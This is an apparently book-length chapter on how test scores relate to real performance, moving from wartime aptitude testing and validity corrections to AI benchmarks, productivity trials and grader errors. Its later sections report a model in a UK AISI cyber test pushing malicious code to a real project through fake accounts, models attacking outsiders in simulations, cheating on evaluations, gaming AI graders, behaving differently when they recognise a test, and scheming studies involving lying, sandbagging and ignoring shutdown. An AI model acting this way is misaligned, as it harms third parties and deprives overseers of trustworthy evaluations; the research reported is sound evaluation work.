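The wartime test scores of over half a million men also survived on punched cards. In *Tests as Long Range Predictors of Vocational Careers*, Thorndike (1956) reported tracing a trial sample of 1,500 who had taken the tests in 1943. He found out what more than 1,000 of them were doing ten years later. Of the 29 who were accountants, 15 had been in the top third of the sample on arithmetic reasoning and only three in the bottom third. The accountants with higher incomes had also done better than the other accountants on arithmetic, reading, reaction speed and finger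 dexterity.

Thorndike wondered whether the last two results were luck. He had compared many tests with many small groups, and some of the other findings made little sense. For example, successful insurance salesmen differed from unsuccessful ones only on tests of motor coordination. So he started again with about 17,000 men, using veterans' records to find their addresses and a credit-checking company to interview those who ignored his letters.

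He and Elizabeth Hagen published the results in 1959 as *Ten Thousand Careers*. Occupations still differed in their average scores, mostly in sensible ways. But within an occupation, they found no convincing evidence that the tests predicted who would be more successful. The pattern among the 27 accountants who had reported their incomes didn't hold up.

Ability may still matter to a career. Everybody in the study had passed a screening test, so it could not show, for instance, whether truck drivers need some minimum of verbal ability. Income is also a crude measure of success. *Do grades and tests predict adult accomplishment?*, a review covering scientists, physicians, managers and others, found that academic ability and grades generally had a low positive relationship with later accomplishment. That relationship is much weaker than the one between the pilot scores and flight training.

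### The criterion problem

Psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good measure of success the *criterion problem*. Outside the military, they have mostly relied on supervisors' ratings, because ratings are cheap to collect and nearly every worker has a supervisor. The psychologist Rains Wallace complained in 1965 that his colleagues were choosing "criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate".

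Ratings have well-known faults. A supervisor who likes an employee may give high marks for everything, or give the whole team nearly the same mark. Researchers spent decades redesigning the forms. They replaced bare numbers with descriptions of behaviour, and in one version they hid the scale and had someone else work out the score. *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* concludes that none of these changes improved ratings dramatically. Training grades and output are more objective, but each covers only part of a job. A trainee can get good grades and then prove unreliable at work, and a packer can fill many boxes but damage the contents.

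A scoring error in the 1970s made the American armed forces take the problem more seriously. In January 1976 they began to use a single entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* recounts how Sims, an analyst at the research organisation, found that recruits' scores were 15 to 17 percentile points too high. The new versions of the test were easier than the old ones, and the table for converting raw scores into percentiles did not allow for this. The Defense Department doubted that the error was so large, but outside testing companies confirmed it. By then the services had taken in about 360,000 people whose correct scores would have disqualified them.

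The error left the recruits' ranking roughly the same. A correlation doesn't change if everyone's score rises by 15 points, so even an excellent validity coefficient would not have shown that the threshold was wrong. AI developers face the same risk if they set a threshold on one version of a benchmark and then apply it to an easier one.

The services corrected the scale in October 1980. They now had a huge number of recruits whom they had meant to reject, but no good measure of how well anyone did a military job. This led to a large research project in which the four services built some 16 types of performance measure, including hands-on tests in which soldiers did parts of their actual work. In the Army's share of the project, Jeffrey McHenry and colleagues reported in 1990 how well tests of general cognitive ability predicted five aspects of performance among 4,039 soldiers in nine jobs:

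| Aspect of performance | Correlation with ability tests |
|---|---|
| General soldiering skills | .65 |
| Technical skill in the soldier's own job | .63 |
| Effort and leadership | .31 |
| Fitness and military bearing | .20 |
| Personal discipline | .16 |

These figures include a correction for range restriction. The same tests were excellent or nearly useless, depending on which aspect of performance the Army wanted to predict. Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured each aspect. The two skill measures relied on hands-on tests and written tests of job knowledge, and people who are good at written aptitude tests may also be good at written knowledge tests. The other three relied more on ratings and personnel records. Still, asking how well ability predicts "performance" only makes sense if the question specifies which kind.

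### Why a good test can look useless among the best

Range restriction is the narrowing of scores that happens when researchers study only a selected group. It usually lowers the correlation between scores and performance. The 1943 pilot trainees are a famous example. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, describe how Thorndike compared all 1,036 men in his analysis with those who would have met the stricter standards in force at the end of the war. Every test predicted success in the full group, but in the selected group some correlations were no longer statistically significant and one had turned negative. Thorndike's figures, published in 1949, show that the correlation for the overall pilot score fell from .64 in the full group to .18 in the selected group, which contained only 136 men.

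If researchers know how much the spread has narrowed, they can estimate the effect with a formula that Karl Pearson published in 1903:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, r′ is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the full group. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

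Suppose that benchmark scores correlate .90 with success at real work across all AI models, from tiny ones to the best. Among the leading models, the scores spread only a quarter as widely, so u is .25:

r′ = .90 × .25 / √(1 − .81 + .81 × .0625) = .225 / .49 = .46

The benchmark is just as accurate for the leading models, but their scores are closer together. Suppose benchmark scores and work scores both have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and a benchmark score predicts a model's work score with a typical error of about 8.7 points. The error is the same for the leading models, but their benchmark scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, so the error is larger than most of the differences between them. The benchmark is therefore a poor way to choose between two strong models, even though it is very good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

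Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation in the full group from the one observed in a selected group. This correction assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the errors are equally large at every score level. Carretta and Ree cite a study of 147,288 Navy test results in which the corrected figures were always closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones, though they were less accurate when selection was extreme. On benchmarks, the relationship stops being a straight line once the best models get nearly everything right, because their scores bunch together at the top while their real abilities may still differ.

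The opposite mistake is to make the spread too wide. In an invented example from Carretta and Ree, a student studies only the highest and lowest fifths of a group and gets a correlation of .53, where the corrected figure is .27. A study that mixes very small models with the most advanced ones can exaggerate the correlation in the same way. Whether .90 or .46 is the right figure depends on the decision being made, and a company comparing three leading models should want .46.

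### From .51 to .31

Link believed that a test needed a new trial in every job, because it could work for one group of inspectors and fail for another. From the late 1970s, the American psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation was an illusion. If the true correlation is .28 everywhere and each study has 75 people, chance alone will spread most of the results between about .07 and .49. Differences in range restriction and rating quality will spread them further. Schmidt and Hunter concluded that employers could pool the studies and apply the result to similar jobs without a new trial, an approach called *validity generalisation*.

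Their 1998 summary of the evidence put the validity of cognitive ability tests for predicting job performance at .51. It became one of the most cited papers in the field. The figure came from several hundred studies of a US government test, the General Aptitude Test Battery, in jobs of medium complexity:

| Step | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average in the studies | .28 |
| Corrected for unreliable ratings | .36 |
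| Also corrected for range restriction | .51 |

The first correction allows for disagreement between supervisors. If two supervisors' ratings correlate .60, part of each rating is noise that no test could predict. Dividing .28 by the square root of .60 estimates what the correlation would be with perfectly reliable ratings. The second correction assumed that the workers' scores had only two thirds of the spread that applicants' scores would have had.

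Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rejected the second correction in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. About 80% of the studies had tested people who already had the job, and in the rest the employers never saw the scores. So employers had selected these workers by something other than the test, such as an interview, which would narrow the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview results and test scores correlate.

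Sackett and colleagues calculated how large that effect could be. If a firm hires the top 30% of applicants by a method that correlates .50 with the test, the spread of test scores among those hired is still 90% of the spread among applicants. For it to drop to two thirds, almost every firm would need to have hired very selectively with a method nearly identical to the test. They found no hiring methods that correlated with ability tests much above .50. In 264 later studies with the same government test, the spread was 94% of that among applicants. The effect was also small in the 1943 pilot group, where leaving out everyone who would have failed the ordinary screening exam removed almost half the men but lowered the tests' average correlation with success in early training by less than .10.

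They therefore corrected only for unreliable ratings. Their average across the American studies and two European reviews was .31 for cognitive ability. The estimates for most other hiring methods also fell by between .10 and .20, and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, ranked first.

*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the higher figure, arguing that corrections are also appropriate in studies of current employees. It rejects the conclusion that ability tests are much less valid than psychologists had thought. Other critics object that the .31 combines simple and complex jobs, although ability matters more in complex ones. Sackett and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that the estimates for interviews and other methods also cover all kinds of jobs, so a fair comparison should treat ability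 tests the same way.

The case against the old correction is strong, because its defenders have to explain how the spread could have shrunk so much, but the case for exactly .31 is weaker. Sackett and colleagues preferred no correction to a doubtful one and accepted that this might make their estimate slightly too low. The right answer also depends on which applicants are considered. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) had already warned that the choice of reference population has important consequences for the estimated validity of the military entrance test.

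The difference matters modestly to an employer. If we pick two applicants at random, the one with the higher score will be the better worker about 67% of the time if the validity is .51, and about 60% of the time if it is .31. The dispute lasted so long partly because the 1998 summary gave only the corrected figures. The later summary also gave the observed correlations, as *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* points out, so readers can see how much of each estimate comes from data and how much from assumptions.

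### What can serve as a criterion for AI

AI evaluators could repeat the 1943 experiment fairly cheaply. The Air Forces had to pay for hundreds of failed trainees, but an evaluator can give weak and strong models the same assignments and discard the bad work. Range restriction is therefore easier to avoid with models than with people. Deciding what counts as good work and finding someone to judge it are harder.

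Much of the research still stops before that point. Prunty and colleagues matched AI systems to employees' ratings of their own work. They checked their method on simulated systems with known abilities, to see whether it would recover the right profile. This shows that the calculation works, but not that a system with a high suitability score does the job well, and the score isn't meant as a probability of success. They also had to drop two abilities because the language models' ratings of the questions didn't agree. One was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, which many office jobs require throughout the day.

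The most direct criterion is paid work. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with years of experience in those occupations. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, based on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

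The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. GDPval gave the model the files and instructions it needed, and mostly required a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The freelance projects included architecture, animation and video, and typically took a person more than a day. An attempt failed if a reasonable client would have rejected the work. A model could be very useful for the first kind of work and hopeless at the second. Both figures are old, and newer models do better, but a single "real work" score would have hidden this difference and could hide similar ones in future.

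The freelance projects also show range restriction in the criterion. The six agents in the first results each completed between 0.8% and 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about two to six. No benchmark could have predicted the agents' order, because their completion rates hardly differed. Link may have had the same problem with his shotgun-shell inspectors.

### Code that passes its tests and code that people accept

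Software is a good place to compare test scores with real use, because programmers keep records of which changes they accept. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, a model has to fix a real problem in a public software project, and a program runs tests on the result.

In 2026 the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 fixes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. They also rejected some human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, and METR corrected for this inconsistency. The correction serves the same purpose as the one for supervisors who disagree.

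A benchmark score of 60% on such tasks would therefore support the claim that about 60% of a model's fixes pass the tests, but not that maintainers could use 60% of them as they stand. METR warned against reading the result as a fixed limit on what the models could do. The models had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer can.

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The unit is easy to understand, which may be why it caught on. The ADeLe Team, which has a rival method to promote, objects that a single dimension predicts less than several do.

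Another problem is that the time a task takes depends on who does it. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A model with a one-hour time horizon might therefore save a newcomer an hour but save someone who knows the code only a few minutes.

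### Whether AI saves people time

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had good benchmark scores for the time. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

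That last figure is a reason to worry about using people's impressions as the criterion. Experts judging their own work got the direction of the effect wrong, so a survey of them would have supported the benchmarks.

Other trials found benefits. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined experiments on 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and estimated that those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, and the most experienced gained little.

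The studies used different tools and measured different things, so their results can't be averaged. But within the customer-support study, workers with the same assistant benefited from it by very different amounts. Productivity depends on the user, the task and how the work would otherwise be done, as well as on the model, so a benchmark that measures only the model can't predict how much time an office will save.

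METR's attempt to update its trial also ran into a selection problem, because people become less willing to work without a tool as they come to depend on it. Data from late 2025 suggested that AI now saved time, about 18% for programmers who had taken part before and 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no saving. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial missed the largest savings. METR thought the true saving was probably larger than its estimates and began to redesign the study.

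### Records from systems in use

Companies and regulators also collect data on AI systems already at work. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the records on self-driving cars. California has required companies to report how often a test car's automated system disengaged, and a federal agency collects reports of crashes. These counts alone don't show which company's cars are safer, because a company that drives more miles, or drives in heavier traffic, can have more incidents even if its cars are safer. Link had counted only one kind of shell to avoid a similar problem.

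Dividing crash counts by miles driven makes them easier to compare. One study compared 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers. Such a comparison still has to match the roads, the weather and the kinds of crash. Severe crashes are so rare that Lin and colleagues estimate it would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference. The company that runs the cars usually has the best data, but it also has an interest in the result.

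Many AI systems now help employers find and rank job applicants, and evaluating them raises the same difficulty. Developers often train and test these systems on records of who clicked, applied or got a reply. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, note that such records mix up several things. A recruiter may ignore a candidate because she is unqualified, or because the system listed her on the third page. If a new system predicts the old records better, that doesn't show that employers using it hire better people. Showing that would require a follow-up of the people hired, preferably including some whom the system would have rejected, as in 1943.

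### When the work itself can be checked

Some work can be checked before anyone uses it, so there is no need to predict its quality from test scores. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. A model can write its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small, well-understood program then checks every step. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, whatever the model scored on mathematics exams. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually far easier than checking the proof.

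A work sample of this kind can also overturn a forecast based on aptitude. If a model with mediocre exam scores proves an open conjecture, the exams failed to measure some of its ability. The proof shows what the model has done, but it is a less safe basis for predicting whether the model will prove the next theorem. The best evidence for that prediction would be a record of many attempts, including the failures.

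Most work is harder to check than a proof. The maintainers' verdicts show that automatic tests for software miss things people care about, such as whether others can understand the code later. A mistake in a legal opinion or a treatment plan may go unnoticed for years. Even so, a company can often test a model on the work itself instead of inferring its performance from general ability. It can give the model a few hundred of last year's cases whose outcomes the company already knows, provided that neither the cases nor their outcomes were in the training data. Münsterberg's tram companies needed an aptitude test because trying out every applicant on a busy street would have been slow and dangerous, a reason that doesn't apply where a trial is quick and safe.

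## How test conditions and the test-taker change a score

Even a trial on real work can mislead an employer if people try harder than usual when watched. In his 1949 textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, Lee Cronbach distinguished *maximum performance*, what a person can do when trying hard, from *typical performance*, what the person usually does. An arithmetic exam measures the first, and a questionnaire about punctuality is meant to measure the second.

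In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared maximum and typical performance among some 1,400 American supermarket cashiers. To measure maximum performance, they had each cashier ring up a standard trolley of groceries as quickly and accurately as possible. To measure typical performance, they used records from the shops' electronic tills of how fast the same people worked on ordinary days. The two speeds correlated only .14 among new cashiers and .32 among experienced ones, so a shop that hired the fastest cashiers on the test would often have missed those who were fastest in daily work.

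A model's capabilities and propensities differ in a similar way, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them separately. *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the institute's alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether models will misbehave when they get the chance.

### Coaching, practice, effort and faking

Companies that coach students for the SAT, an American college admissions test, have often advertised large gains. They tend to compare a student's scores before and after the course, but students who take no course also improve when they retake the test. Derek Briggs reviewed the better-controlled research in 2009 and estimated that coaching raises the total score by about 30 points, on a scale from 400 to 1600.

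Practice alone also raises scores modestly. In 2007 John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies of people who had retaken ability tests and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. People gained more when they got the same questions again.

Researchers disagree about how much effort affects scores. Angela Duckworth and colleagues reported in 2011 that offering rewards raised intelligence test scores by 0.64 of a standard deviation on average, but in 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac found much smaller effects in adult volunteers. Either way, effort makes low scores harder to interpret than high ones, because trying harder won't get someone who can't do algebra through an algebra exam, but boredom may cause someone who can to fail it.

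Faking is mainly a problem in questionnaires about typical performance, where applicants can guess which answers the employer wants. But the ability to fake is weak evidence that people do. In research for the US Army's job performance project, Leaetta Hough and colleagues found in 1990 that soldiers could distort their answers when told to. Real applicants showed little sign of doing so, and the questionnaires predicted performance about as well as before.

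Some people deliberately score low, for example to claim compensation for a memory loss they don't have. Psychologists can sometimes catch them with questions that have two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 35 or less out of 100 less than once in 500 times, so a score that low suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. The check misses anyone who aims for 50, because that score looks like honest guessing.

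### Questions a model has seen before

Exam designers try to keep questions from circulating. Peh and colleagues describe computerised exams that limit how often each question appears, because a question no longer measures the same thing once candidates have shared it. Public benchmarks lack this protection, so their questions and answers may end up in a model's training data, which AI researchers call *contamination*.

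To find out how much seeing test problems in training raises a model's score, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new school mathematics problems in 2024 to match those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and scores tended to drop further for models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K problems. The scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Those models may well have seen GSM8K in training, but they had also learned to solve problems of that kind.

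New questions may be harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove contamination. Evaluators can check the difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to a model whose training ended before either set existed. Exam designers also write equivalent questions by changing only the features that shouldn't affect difficulty. In a problem about dividing 48 apples among 6 children, the apples and children can become coins and sailors, but an extra step in the calculation would make it a different question. This method catches a model that has memorised answers. It is less useful when a developer has trained a model heavily on one type of question, because the type stays the same.

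### How the setup raises or lowers a score

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and attempts that an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance. A person brings much of this to an exam, including the habit of checking answers. A model may need added software, such as a place to store notes or the calculator used in the GSM8K paper, and may score far lower without it. Underestimating a model's ability is especially serious in decisions about safety. Developers' filters can also hide an ability, so UK AISI sometimes tests models with the filters switched off, although the public uses them with the filters on.

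ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup can affect a score. The benchmark gives a model a series of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

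| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These figures are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), except for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which is from ARC Prize's list of results. The list doesn't specify the setup, but it is presumably the adapted one. Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and lower in the second. Gemini 4 Argon is 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and less than 3 behind in the other.

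Evaluators can't convert a score from the standard setup into one from the adapted setup by adding a fixed number of points. When ARC Prize raised the earlier GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum, its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard setup but only from 98.4% to 98.6% in the adapted one. This is partly because 98.4% leaves almost no room for improvement. But the adapted setup also seems to have made up for a lack of reasoning effort, since TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none.

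OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether to score models on a standard setup or on one adapted to each model. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that no benchmark measures a model apart from the technology around it, and ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison requires the same setup for everyone. OpenAI's point is correct, and an identical setup may suit one company's models better than another's. Orchestras allow for a similar difference by letting each violinist audition on her own violin. But if every developer builds its own setup, a high score may be partly due to the engineers' work on that setup. The adapted score is better evidence of what a customer can get from the whole system and of what the system can do at its best, while the standard score better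 shows how models cope with the same limited help.

Reporters mixed scores from the two setups. TNW admits that its own coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's score.

Examiners faced a milder version of this problem with calculators, which the SAT began to allow in 1994. Peh and colleagues cite a study of a mathematical reasoning test that found the calculator's effect varied from question to question. The designers of the main American school assessment now classify each mathematics question by whether a calculator is irrelevant, optional or necessary. ARC Prize could similarly report which games the models solve only when their reasoning is preserved.

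### Errors by the grader

Human examiners differ in how strict they are, and one examiner's strictness can drift over months of marking. A scoring program doesn't drift, but its fixed rule can be wrong in the same way every time. Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. On one of the benchmarks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

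Peh and colleagues have a formula that shows what such a floor does to a score. They developed it for people who paste a question into an AI assistant, but it applies to any cheap strategy. If a test-taker who can't do a task falls back on a strategy that succeeds with probability c, the chance of passing is

P = c + (1 − c) × F

where F is the chance of really being able to do the task. With c at .38, an agent that passes half the tasks has an F of (.50 − .38) / .62, or about .19. A score of 50% would then mean that the agent could do roughly one task in five. This assumes that the agent does nothing whenever it can't do a task. An agent that tries and makes a mess of the booking would have a lower score and a higher F.

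Many evaluators use a language model as the grader when no simple rule will do. They then need to know whether it agrees with competent people, and the plain percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers. They would agree on 82% of them by luck (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1), so if they actually agree on 88%, they have achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance:

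(.88 − .82) / (1 − .82) = .33

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement figure with this correction. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share among all papers could be quite different. Three language models checked his coding of the papers, and their results mostly matched his.

Some tests also use a language model to play the customer. In research that Caban cites, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, and simulated customers made hard tasks look harder than they were with real people. These errors would remain even if a grader marked every conversation correctly.

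A model that has learned what earns points can exploit these weaknesses. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His view is based on use, not measurement. People who test humans call the milder form test-wiseness, such as choosing the longest answer when in doubt.

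### What a model says and what it does

One way employers learn about candidates' typical performance is to ask them, using situational judgement tests that describe a dilemma at work and have the candidate choose a response. Peh and colleagues note that these tests help predict job performance but measure judgement indirectly, because the candidate only picks a described action.

What people say they will do can differ greatly from what they do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. But the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who let the couple in.

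AISI avoided that problem when it investigated an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

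Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue its task or asked it whether attacking this person was within the rules and whether it would do harm.

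After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When it simply carried on, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The instruction changed its behaviour much more than the facts had.

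Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. In runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. In many of the attacks, then, the model may never have considered whether real people would be hurt. A questionnaire about ethics would have missed this, because its questions would have prompted the model to consider the harm.

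### When a model recognises the test

To see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on them. This table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
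|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

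Two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties. GPT-5.5's rate might rise without those difficulties or with better tools.

Models that recognise a test can distort these figures in either direction. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt, and so look worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. The newer Claude models, which attacked least, were also much more likely to raise that possibility. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over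 whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training.

How often a model recognises a test also depends on how researchers measure it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% figure is closer to typical performance, and the 45% figure is closer to maximum performance. The 2% is more relevant to judging whether recognition changed what the model did, as long as the written reasoning is a fair record of what influenced it.

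Employers have long known that people behave well in interviews, and they can observe them later on the job. With models, the doubt is about whether test results carry over to real use, the step Kane calls extrapolation. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats this as a separate question of validity. Evaluators could run the same scenario with more and less realistic details and see whether a model's behaviour changes along with its recognition that it is being tested.

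### Apes, a clever horse and "scheming"

Before the incident, a group at AISI had warned colleagues against reading too much into what models say and do in tests. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compares research on AI *scheming* with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

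Early research on teaching sign language to apes seemed promising. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She may have been coining a name for the swan, or signing about some water and then a bird. Her trainers noted the most impressive moments but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. They had also raised her like a child, which made them generous in interpreting her signs.

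Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk in sign language. He recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed trainers unintentionally prompting the signs they wanted, much as the owner of Clever Hans, a horse famous for seeming to do arithmetic, had shown him when to stop tapping his hoof without meaning to. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to demand an orange repeatedly. The idea that Nim simply kept signing until he got what he wanted fitted the records better than the idea that he was using grammar.

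Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming, where many claims rest on striking examples. In the best-known one, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a visual impairment, to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Later accounts seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Other studies lack a comparison that could rule out an ordinary explanation. In one, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when researchers instructed them to. This shows that models can underperform on purpose, but also that they follow instructions, and Hough's soldiers could also fake on request. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about models that sometimes ignore an order to shut down after being told to finish a task at all costs. If a model wavered in the same way between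 two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, people would not see it as a threat to humanity.

They also object to words such as "pretending" and "knows", which imply an explanation the experiment hasn't tested. A model that can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations may not notice when it is being tested itself.

These criticisms apply only in part to the replay study, which counted attacks, varied the information one step at a time and included several models. Nobody had designed the original incident to tempt the model into an attack, either. But Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its bad arguments always supported carrying on. A more mundane possibility is that a model gives more weight to a plan already in its summary than to new facts that count against the plan. Researchers could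 distinguish between these explanations by using a harmless plan, such as repairing a program with an outdated tool, and adding facts showing that the tool won't work. If the model carried on regardless, its behaviour would have less to do with harm or excuses and more to do with how it uses summaries.

### What to report with a score

To help readers judge contamination, evaluators should report when the questions became public and, if the developer discloses it, when the training data ends. A score on newly written questions is more informative than either date. Peh and colleagues point out that the makers of secure tests for people publish their specifications and evidence but keep the questions private. AI evaluators can do the same, but outsiders then can't check for faulty questions, so someone independent should have access to them.

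Evaluators should report the model's version, tools, number of attempts, reasoning effort and any filters. When setups differ as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3, evaluators should publish one result from a common setup and another from the best setup they could find, and label both.

The useful measures of a grader are its chance-corrected agreement with competent people and the score it gives an agent that does nothing. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of .67 for exploratory work, .70 for scoring safety and risk, and .80 when the result determines whether a model may be released. The exact thresholds are partly a matter of judgement, but it makes sense to require closer agreement when more depends on the result.

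Evaluators of behaviour should report the number of runs in which the model mentioned a test or a simulation, and how it behaved in those runs and in the others. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real, because Mythos 5 wrote the same about a real person. Evaluators should use separate columns for what a model did and what it said when asked, and include the exact wording of the question. If a report quotes a startling line from a model's reasoning, it should also give the number of runs the researchers searched to find it.

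## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the setting of thresholds

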